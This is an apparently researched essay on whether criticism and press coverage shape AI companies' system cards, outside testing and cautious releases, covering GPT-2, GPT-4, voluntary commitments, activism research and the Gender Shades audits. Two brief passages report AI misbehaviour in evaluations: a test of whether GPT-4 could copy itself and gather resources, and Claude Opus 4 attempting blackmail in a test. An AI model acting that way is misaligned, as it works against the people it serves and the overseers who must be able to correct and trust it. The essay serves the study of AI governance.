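# Whether public attention and online discourse change AI companies' practices on third-party testing and system cards

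## Where system cards, outside testing and cautious releases came from

A system card is a report an AI company publishes about what one of its models can do, where it fails, which dangers the company tested for and which safeguards it added. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card", while Google uses "model card". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page calls them "simple, structured overviews", and by November 2026 it linked to more than fifty, for chatbots, image and music generators and robots. As these reports developed, companies also began letting outsiders test some models, often before release, and sometimes delaying a model or giving it only to selected users.

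Companies adopted system cards, outside testing and cautious releases before any law required them to, so it is hard to tell why they did. They may have been responding to public criticism, press coverage and online commentary, or to governments, rivals, their own alarming test results or their employees' beliefs. The early history helps separate these explanations, because a company that acted before anyone complained could not have been responding to complaints.

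### The main terms

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 is a fairly typical example. It covers twelve areas of risk, including invented facts, hate speech, weapons, privacy and cybersecurity. It also compares answers from an early version of the model with answers from the released version to show what the safeguards changed. OpenAI warned that it had "cherry picked" these examples, and the card does not cover image input or custom fine-tuning (further training for a particular use).

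The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the card as an appendix, also gives no details of the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) measured such gaps by checking ten developers' public documents against 100 indicators. OpenAI met every indicator on GPT-4's capabilities, 57% of those on its risks and 14% of those on computing power. None of the ten developers offered an assessment of how well its safeguards worked that was done by a third party or that outsiders could reproduce.

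A third-party test is an examination of a model by people outside the company that built it. Some testers get special access, such as to an unreleased version or one without the final safeguards, while others use the public product. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, expects such tests to confirm a developer's own findings and to add independence and expertise. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls an independent evaluation a "snapshot" of a given system, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

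An external audit checks whether a company's controls exist and work. A tester might check whether a model will help someone write malicious code. An auditor would also check whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether it protects the model from theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors draw extensively on non-public information and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would withstand deception. The lowest level is close to a thorough third-party test, so testing and auditing differ partly in degree. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments at the start of 2026 lacked features standard in older industries.

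The last term, "safety framework", means a company's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a given danger level. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards. The developer then evaluates the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can check either step, but the developer writes the rules and makes the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

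### Model cards, 2018

The model card began as a remedy for biased software. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should publish a one- to two-page record with it. Eight of the nine authors listed Google email addresses, and the ninth was at the University of Toronto. They presented the idea at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019, with worked examples for detectors of smiles in photographs and of toxic comments.

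The template in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Its main demand is that developers break down test results by group and by combinations of groups. A face detector that does well on average may still fail often on darker-skinned women, and a single accuracy figure would hide that. The paper compares model cards with the data sheets that come with electronic components. It also cites car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

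Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked for one large company, devised their proposal partly in response to problems that outsiders had made public. They complained that systematic errors in commercial systems came to light only after the systems were in use and the people affected had reported their experiences. Their leading example was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face and went on to document the problem with other researchers.

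The template also allowed for secrecy from the start. Mitchell and colleagues noted that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and that the section on model details should not force them to reveal proprietary techniques. None of the nine headings concerns dangerous abilities such as help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its GPT-4 card drew on model cards, but much of the content was different.

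### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

An early, well-documented case of a company holding back a language model is GPT-2, which OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages, and could continue an opening line for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to give the field time to discuss the implications.

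In its February post, OpenAI set no timetable for larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called "staged release", in which it would publish a family of models gradually and study the effects after each step. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the company's stance. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts four sizes released over nine months. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. OpenAI slightly changed its parameter counts along the way.

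| Release, 2019 | Parameters, as first stated | Parameters, as restated in August | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | 100% |

Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI shared the unreleased full model with four research organisations, an early form of outside testing before release. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written text deceives people. A centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists and extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in Cornell's research had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for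 real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of GPT-2's samples. OpenAI added that a partner's findings could still change its plan to release the full model.

Many machine-learning researchers reacted to the February announcement with scorn. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the founder of the programming library Keras, had called it an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. In a blog post carried by Zeus News, Zachary Lipton wrote that the researcher Anima Anandkumar had accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait. In a complaint reprinted by The Next Web, Matt Gardner said that journalists had seen the large model but he knew of no researcher who had. Others objected that secrecy made the work hard to replicate and verify.

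The caution had defenders too. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that AI policy specialists reacted largely positively, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The online magazine The Gradient published an essay in favour of withholding the model and another against, which argued that people would learn to distrust written text much as they had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) gave arguments for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

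If this reaction influenced OpenAI at all, it pushed the company towards a faster release. OpenAI did not cite the criticism when it explained its May decision. The factors it listed included the chance that others would soon replicate the model, demand for beneficial uses and "the input of stakeholders and experts", which could include some of the critics. There is stronger evidence that replication influenced OpenAI. The company said that the spread of similar systems had informed its decision, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. By then it had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review.

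Hugging Face, and the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, explicitly adopted similar staged releases. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute, applauded OpenAI's intention but doubted that it had warranted "all the fanfare". Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking with the company and other researchers. In his case, specialists argued successfully for caution while much of the public argument ran against it.

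### The GPT-4 system card, 2023

In 2022, OpenAI published a document on the risks and limitations of its image generator DALL-E 2, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists ahead of the company's later system cards. The GPT-4 card of March 2023 was much more prominent, and it described the work of outside testers. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022, the month the model finished training. It engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They did red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, and OpenAI gave them early versions of the model as well as versions with unfinished safeguards.

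The Alignment Research Center, an outside non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. OpenAI called this evaluation preliminary.

According to the card, OpenAI chose the testers for their earlier research or experience, so the group leaned towards people with advanced degrees or industry backgrounds, and most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. OpenAI thought this way of recruiting probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. It also stated that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. The testers were contributing their expertise to OpenAI's own safety work, and the company decided what to do with their findings, so they lacked the independence an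 external audit requires.

### Conviction or pressure

The dates support the view that insiders started these practices. OpenAI predicted in its charter, published almost a year before GPT-2, that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It recruited GPT-4's testers three months before ChatGPT turned language models into a mass-market product and a political subject. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the GPT-2 decision was an attempt to create precedents. He argued that a field hoping to build much more powerful systems would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that none existed yet.

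Critics in 2019 had a different explanation from the company's, in which outside attention shaped the release because OpenAI wanted the coverage. OpenAI had given a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration version of GPT-2, according to a Fortune (2025) article about Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, accusing it of rewriting its safety history. CSET noted that the refusal to publish attracted more attention than the quality of the text. Lipton thought that both accounts might be partly true. He found it plausible that the staff were sincerely worried, but also thought the company had a record of using its blog to push immature work into the news.

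OpenAI's later conduct fits sincere worry somewhat better than a publicity stunt. A stunt would have served its purpose in February, but OpenAI held back the full model until November, lost goodwill among researchers over the delay, and put work into partnerships and detection. This doesn't rule out a desire for publicity, but it counts against the idea that critics had forced the company to be careful, since the loudest critics wanted the model released.

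For model cards the evidence is more mixed, because Mitchell and colleagues were openly responding to failures that outsiders had exposed. Even so, general public concern explains little about which companies disclosed what. The ten developers that Bommasani and colleagues scored for transparency in 2023 all worked amid the same surge of interest in AI, yet their totals ranged from 12 out of 100 for Amazon to 54 for Meta. Differences between the companies, such as their business models or staff, must account for much of that spread. Public pressure more plausibly explains the next step, when many companies publicly promised to follow practices that a few had chosen for themselves.

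### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These were public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises, which were to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that officials acknowledged some companies already did some of these things. The joint promise by all seven to let outside experts test systems before release was new.

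The second text came from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Much of the later criticism is based on the wording of these two texts.

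| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | General-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" |
| Publication | Reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope" | A safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France; also to "publicly report" capabilities and limitations |
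| Outside testing | "Internal and external red-teaming", for all major public releases within scope | "Internal and external red-teaming"; risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| What companies may withhold | Results on dangerous capabilities that it would not be responsible to disclose | Details that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit |

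The 2023 promise on reports is the more specific of the two. Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. But the companies did not define "significant" or set a deadline, so a report published weeks after a model's release would not clearly break the promise. The scope clause matters even more because, read literally, it covers only models that surpass everything already on the market. A company that had only caught up with its rivals would not owe a report.

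The companies promised to draw on "independent domain experts" for outside testing, but did not say who would choose them, what access they would get or whether they could publish. A separate promise about "third-party discovery" covered bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses after release. An Associated Press story carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

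The Seoul text put more emphasis on company-wide rules than on reports about single models. An October 2023 UK government paper had outlined this approach, calling it "responsible capability scaling". Companies would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place. In Seoul the signatories agreed to publish similar frameworks, naming the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explaining how they would stay below them. In the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Some signatories already had such a framework, including OpenAI, which had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023.

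The language on involving outsiders is weaker. In AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models and frameworks. A company that involved nobody could satisfy that clause by saying so. The signatories also affirmed a commitment to "current best practices", including external red-teaming and public reporting, but dropped the 2023 list of what a report should contain. They broadened the definition of a frontier model to include models that match the best ones without surpassing them.

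Governments brokered both sets of promises, and neither text created a body to enforce them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge "whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". Much of the checking was left to journalists, researchers and anyone else willing to compare what a company did with what it had promised.

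## How outside attention could change a company's decision, and how one could tell

Journalists and researchers can show that an AI company has broken a promise, but they can't fine it or stop a release. Their criticism matters when it prompts someone who can hurt the company to act. Customers can leave, employees can quit, investors can sell, rivals can exploit the embarrassment and lawmakers can regulate. Criticism can also help staff who already wanted a different decision and were losing the argument. Most of the research on these kinds of pressure comes from campaigns against older industries such as timber, food and oil, so not all of it applies to AI.

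### When a company gives in

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, use the term "private politics" for pressure that activists put directly on companies instead of going through legislatures, agencies or courts. They model a campaign as an offer with a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The reward might be public praise, or a promise to leave the company alone. The harm might be a boycott, bad press, trouble with recruiting, a higher cost of raising money or unwelcome interest from politicians. The company gives in only if

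π(demand) + r ≥ π(now) − h

Here π(now) is the company's profit under its current practices, π(demand) is its profit after it changes them, r is the reward and h is the harm. The change must cost the company no more than the reward and the harm combined.

Campaigns for cage-free eggs fit this condition well. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, which has funded many animal-welfare groups, counted about 3,000 corporate policies that advocates had won in a decade. Almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, or 88% of those whose deadlines had passed. For a restaurant chain, switching raises the price of one ingredient by a predictable amount, so even a modest campaign can cost the chain more than giving in.

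A system card also costs little compared with the model it describes, so a campaign for one could succeed for the same reason. Delaying a model is riskier, because a company that falls behind in a close race may lose customers permanently, and nobody can say how large that loss could be. Close competition also gives companies a reason to avoid scandals, since losing staff or having them distracted does more harm when rivals are close. On balance, though, public attention is probably more likely to get companies to publish documents than to delay models.

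The amount of criticism an AI company receives may be a poor way to judge it, because a company may attract complaints by being responsive to them. This could happen if critics of AI companies behave like the activists in Baron and Diermeier's model. Some targets in the model give in when doing so serves their interests, while others refuse on principle. Activists threaten more harm when they think a target is responsive, because they are less likely to have to carry out the threat, which is expensive. In the paper's worked example, the threatened harm quadruples when the chance that the target is responsive rises from 50% to 80%. Activists also demand more from a company that has better practices to begin with.

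The model's assumption that the activist can keep a promise to stop fits online criticism less well. Thousands of people comment on AI companies and nobody can make them all stop, so a company that gives in may not see much less criticism.

### Customers and investors

Boycotts seldom succeed by reducing sales. Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017) that the typical boycott has little impact on sales. People keep buying out of habit, and those who join a boycott may never have been customers, as in his example of animal-rights activists boycotting KFC.

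Boycotts can change what companies do. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies conceded more often when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and that this attention had more effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. King (2011) examined 133 boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), about 25% produced a concession. The target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Boycotts of the most admired companies attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones.

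These figures probably overstate what an ordinary complaint can achieve, because King studied only boycotts that at least one of five national newspapers had reported on. A concession that follows a boycott may also have other causes.

The investor channel is harder to observe in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not publicly traded in 2024 and 2025, so they had no public share price that could fall after bad press. Investors could still object in private or offer less in the next funding round, but outsiders would rarely find out. Google, Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, but they sell so much else that a missing system card is unlikely to affect their share price noticeably. King also wondered in 2017 whether boycotts had become so common that each one mattered less, in which case a company might do better to "wait it out".

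Business customers may have more leverage than the public. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, tried to stop the timber company Boise Cascade from logging old-growth forests. Few shoppers had heard of Boise Cascade, so the group pressured the businesses that bought from it. The copying chain Kinko's agreed quickly, and the hardware chain Home Depot followed. Home Depot's competitor Lowe's gave in before the group had run any advertisements. Boise Cascade then faced losing part of its market and agreed to stop.

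The equivalent customers in AI are the banks, hospitals and software firms that pay for access to models. They could require a system card or a third-party test before buying, and many of them have risk departments that would know what to ask for. A campaign aimed at these buyers would resemble the timber campaign more than a call for individuals to cancel their chatbot subscriptions would.

### Employees and OpenAI's exit agreements

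AI companies depend on a fairly small number of researchers whom rivals are eager to hire, and this gives their staff power. OpenAI's employees showed how much in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

Press coverage and staff discontent together changed one of OpenAI's practices. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was often a large part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left without signing and expected to lose his.

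The report came at a bad time for the company. Three days earlier, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who had led a team with Sutskever that worked on controlling much more capable AI, had also resigned, and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in any document, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. He added that the company had already been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month. On 22 May, Vox published internal documents, including company papers signed by Altman that contained equity provisions. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company,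 except where the promise bound both sides.

This is strong evidence that public exposure affected what OpenAI did. Departing employees had signed these agreements for years without any visible correction, and OpenAI released them within a week of the first article. Altman's claim that a correction was already under way weakens the case a little. But changing the paperwork for future departures would not have freed the people who had already signed, and OpenAI gave no sign before the story appeared that it planned to free them.

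It is less clear whose reaction the company feared. Its staff had an obvious reason to object, since any of them might leave one day and lose money under the clause. Lawyers may have worried too, because American securities rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting wrongdoing to the regulator. OpenAI also conceded little, since it said it had never carried out the threat it gave up. The episode therefore doesn't show that employees and journalists could have made it postpone a profitable model.

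The reversal also helped anyone studying these companies, because former employees could now describe how OpenAI had made its decisions. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks.

### Staff who use criticism to win arguments

Outside criticism can also affect a company even when nobody threatens to leave. A safety researcher who wants another month of testing may get it by reminding a manager of the criticism a competitor received. Such conversations are difficult to see from outside, so the best evidence comes from interviews.

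For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. All had influenced or observed how their companies set priorities for responsible AI, which in this study mostly meant work on fairness and bias. Ten were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. All 16 brought up publicity, specifically fear of bad press, as a major motive for prioritizing this work. Nearly all also mentioned the need to comply with the law.

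Six participants said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready. One said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". Criticism of one company can therefore change a decision at another company that critics haven't mentioned. Publicity could also make legal risk feel more pressing. One participant pointed out that even a weak lawsuit might force a company to hand over embarrassing documents.

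Fear of bad press could also make companies secretive. One participant's employer was working on responsible AI but avoided talking about it or doing anything visible in case someone attacked the effort. Good press was a much weaker motive. The one clear exception was an organisation that received a public ethics award and then felt it had to live up to it.

A participant in an earlier study, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), was much more sceptical. This person, from a large company, said that five years of headlines about the technology industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue", and thought outside pressure had done little to change the company's direction. The study included 12 interviews between September 2022 and January 2023, nine with people working at AI companies and three with outside experts.

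These two findings are compatible, because people can fear bad press even if it rarely costs their company money. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study said that executives also worry about their personal reputations. Such fears might be enough to persuade a company to adopt a cheap safeguard, but probably not to change its plans for a major product. Another participant doubted that any company would care much about responsible AI "until it starts hurting their wallets".

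Both studies have serious limits as evidence about system cards. Wang and colleagues' study recruited participants through the researchers' own networks, social media and referrals, which probably favoured people who already cared about the subject. Most participants worked in fields such as finance, entertainment and manufacturing rather than at AI laboratories. Two of its three authors worked for a company in the responsible-AI business. None of the participants mentioned collective action by employees, although the OpenAI revolt came only weeks after the last interviews. Groves and colleagues studied how companies involve the public in developing AI, not how they test models. The remark about headlines was one person's opinion. Neither study followed a particular decision from criticism to result.

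### Rivals and lawmakers

A company that gives in to pressure has a reason to want its competitors to do the same, because otherwise, as Baron and Diermeier explain, it bears a cost they avoid. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on financing, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to telephone the group's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to follow, and the group accepted. Baron and Diermeier also expect other companies to change before activists target them.

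AI companies watch each other closely. The participant who dismissed the headlines told Groves and colleagues that "all the AI companies just look at each other". Seven of Wang and colleagues' participants said that publicity about companies mistreating or dismissing their responsible-AI teams had given other companies a reason to set themselves apart. This competition does not guarantee better practice, because a company can publish a longer system card without running a harder test. One of the seven complained that a company need not do much to look responsible, because "no one agrees on what's enough".

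Competition can also push the other way. Many of Wang and colleagues' participants thought the excitement over generative AI in 2023 had made people more aware of its harms. But in many of their companies, the desire to build products with it grew faster than concern about those harms.

Lawmakers can affect what companies do even before they pass a law. Some companies in the same study did more than the rules required, either to prepare for stricter rules or to persuade regulators that new ones were unnecessary. But a participant from a financial company saw a risk in doing extra work that might conflict with the eventual law.

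Politicians may also avoid companies that are being boycotted. *Blacklisted Businesses*, from Corporations and Health, summarises a paper on political donations, invitations to testify before Congress and government contracts. The paper found that politicians returned a larger share of companies' donations after a boycott. That could worry an AI company that hopes to sell to the government or influence a bill. But returning a cheque is easy for a politician, so it is weak evidence that public criticism will lead to a law on testing.

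### Publicity in place of change

A company facing public criticism can try to look better without doing what its critics ask. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts of large American companies from 1990 to 2005. They counted the companies' "prosocial claims", or public announcements of good works such as donations or environmental projects. To estimate what would have happened without a boycott, they paired each target with a company of similar size and reputation that had made a similar number of claims beforehand.

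The targets made an average of 2.42 such claims before a boycott and 3.37 after it, while the number fell slightly at the comparison companies. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of claims. But McDonnell and King found no significant change in how much money the companies gave away or how often they worked with partners. They argue that such claims can help a company dilute bad publicity without admitting that its critics have a point.

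An AI company could respond to a complaint about a missing system card with a blog post about its commitment to safety or a grant to outside researchers. Either might be worthwhile, but readers still wouldn't know how the company had tested the model. So an increase in safety announcements after criticism shows that the company noticed the criticism, but not necessarily that it changed its practices.

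A company can also respond with selective disclosure, publishing enough to quiet criticism while leaving out what would allow a real check. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) gives an example from a voluntary American programme for reporting greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003, the electric utilities that took part reported reductions while their total emissions rose. This was legal because the programme let them report successful projects without reporting emissions for the whole company.

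Closer scrutiny can make selective disclosure riskier. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Marquis, Toffel and Zhou examined 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, presumably because they expected more people to check. The number of environmental campaign groups in a country had no overall effect, but the more damaging companies were especially unlikely to disclose selectively where there were many such groups.

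This result may not carry over well to AI. Outsiders can estimate a factory's pollution from its industry and output, and compare the estimate with what its owner reports. They have no similar way to estimate how dangerous an unreleased model is, or to learn what a company found in tests it never mentioned. The study also compared companies across countries rather than following them through a campaign, so it can't show that more criticism makes a given company more honest.

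### A worked example of the choice

The same attention can both encourage a company to publish and discourage it from being frank. Suppose a company is about to release a model and can say nothing, publish a thin system card, or publish a full one. The numbers below are made up, and their units don't matter.

If the company says nothing and people notice, it loses 20 units of reputation, trust and staff time. If p is the chance that they notice, the expected loss from silence is 20p. With a full card, the company loses 2 units in preparation and another 3 in bad headlines, because the card describes the model's worst behaviour. With a thin card, it loses only 1 unit in preparation. The thin card leaves out the alarming results and removes 70% of the expected loss from silence, so the company's total expected loss is 1 + 0.3 × 20p, or 1 + 6p.

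| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.8, headlines cost 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Thin card | 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Full card | 5 | 5 | 8 |

When the chance that people will notice is 0.5, the thin card is cheapest. Critics have then persuaded the company to publish something, but not the results they most need. When the chance rises to 0.8, the full card is cheapest. The switch happens at two-thirds, where both cards cost 5.

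More attention may also make the headlines worse. If the cost of bad headlines doubles from 3 to 6, the full card costs 8 and the thin card is again the better choice for the company. Once headlines cost more than 5, the full card is never the better choice, even if people are certain to notice silence. Anthropic faced such headlines in 2025 after its system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model had attempted blackmail in a test.

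Better-informed critics could reverse the result. Suppose they recognise when a card is thin, so publishing one removes only 40% of the loss from silence. At p = 0.8, the company then loses 10.6 with the thin card and 8 with the full card, even with the worse headlines the full card brings. The company's choice depends on whether critics can tell the two cards apart and whether they punish a company less for reporting a bad result than for hiding it.

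In Lyon and Maxwell's formal model, a company may or may not know how well it has performed on two activities, and it chooses what to reveal. An activist then punishes companies it catches announcing good news while hiding bad news. More pressure from the activist makes companies that are expected to perform poorly disclose more, but it deters some that are expected to perform well from disclosing anything. A company that people already trust gains little by announcing good news, so it may decide not to risk being punished.

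In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company can pass off silence as ignorance only while outsiders are unsure whether it has measured anything. A good internal system for tracking environmental performance therefore makes selective disclosure less attractive to companies with poor expected performance. In AI, a safety framework that names the tests a company must run could have a similar effect, because readers would know which results to ask for.

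### Five tests of influence

It is easy to find changes that followed criticism, but hard to tell what caused them. The same five tests apply to every case, from the face-analysis audits of 2018 to the outside-audit pledge of September 2026.

If criticism changed a company's decision, the change should come after the criticism and sooner than the company had planned. OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements in May 2024 fits this pattern, because the company had no scheduled event that month that would explain it. System cards are harder to judge because people complain about a missing card when a model comes out, which is also when the company is most likely to be finishing one. A dated promise or a draft from before the complaint would suggest that the company was going to publish the card anyway.

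If a similar company that escaped the criticism made the same change at the same time, the criticism probably wasn't the main cause. Researchers could make this comparison with face-analysis companies because an audit had named some and not others. The comparison is harder for the few companies that build the most advanced models, because they all see the same news. McDonnell and King did not match companies by industry in their main analysis, partly because a crisis at one company often spreads to others in the same business. If a rival also improves in response to the criticism, the comparison will make the effect look smaller than it was.

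Emails, leaked documents and accounts from former employees can show what people at a company discussed before they made a decision. Public statements are weaker evidence, because a company may deny that it gave in to avoid inviting more pressure, or claim that it listened in order to look good. Staff who fought for a change may also exaggerate their part in it. Testimony is more credible when it embarrasses the speaker or when a document from the time supports it.

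A company that publishes one late system card after a week of complaints has responded to pressure, but its next card helps show whether the change lasted. If the company publishes that card on time without any complaints, it may have changed how it works. If it doesn't publish one, it probably released the first to quiet the complaints. Even then, the first card can be evidence of influence, but only over that decision.

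Government action, law, competition, the company's own test results and its staff's beliefs could also explain a change, and each leaves different traces. A change caused by law should appear near the date a rule takes effect, and perhaps only where the rule applies. If competition was the cause, the change should follow a rival's move. A company that restricts a model because of its own tests should be able to point to the dangerous result, and should restrict the abilities that produced it. If staff beliefs were decisive, signs of the policy should appear before the criticism, as they did in OpenAI's charter before the company held back GPT-2.

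Several of these causes can also work in sequence. A newspaper story may prompt a senator to write to a company, which then publishes the missing report. The story contributed to the company's decision if the senator would not have written without it, and the letter contributed if the company had ignored the story until the letter arrived.

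## Face-analysis audits that named companies, 2018 to 2020

The closest case to a controlled comparison involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In February 2018, two researchers published the error rates of three companies' products and named the companies. That August, one of the researchers and a new colleague tested the three companies' products again, along with products from two other companies. Researchers call both studies audits, although the studies tested products that any developer could use and did not examine the companies' internal controls.

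### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament for *Gender Shades*. Joy Buolamwini was an MIT student whose own face had gone undetected by face-analysis software. Timnit Gebru did the work at Stanford, but by the time it was published she was at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies the study criticised.

The politicians came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection, compared with 4.4% of a US government test set from 2015.

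In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share. They added Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier research had found that face recognition tends to work best on people from the region where it was developed.

The three products identified gender correctly for 88% to 94% of faces overall. But Microsoft's product was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women and for none of the lighter-skinned men. The other two were wrong for more than 34% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the products were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the error rate of random guessing, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

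To check whether poor photographs from some parliaments had produced this pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and skin tones varied most. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

### Notice, publication and retest

The researchers followed a procedure similar to one used in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named no company. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the results at a conference on 24 February. IBM had already sent her results from a new version of its product, and she published them alongside the old ones.

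IBM released that version 66 days after the December notice. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ 190. *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018) covered Microsoft's announcement and cited the MIT study's figure of 20.8%.

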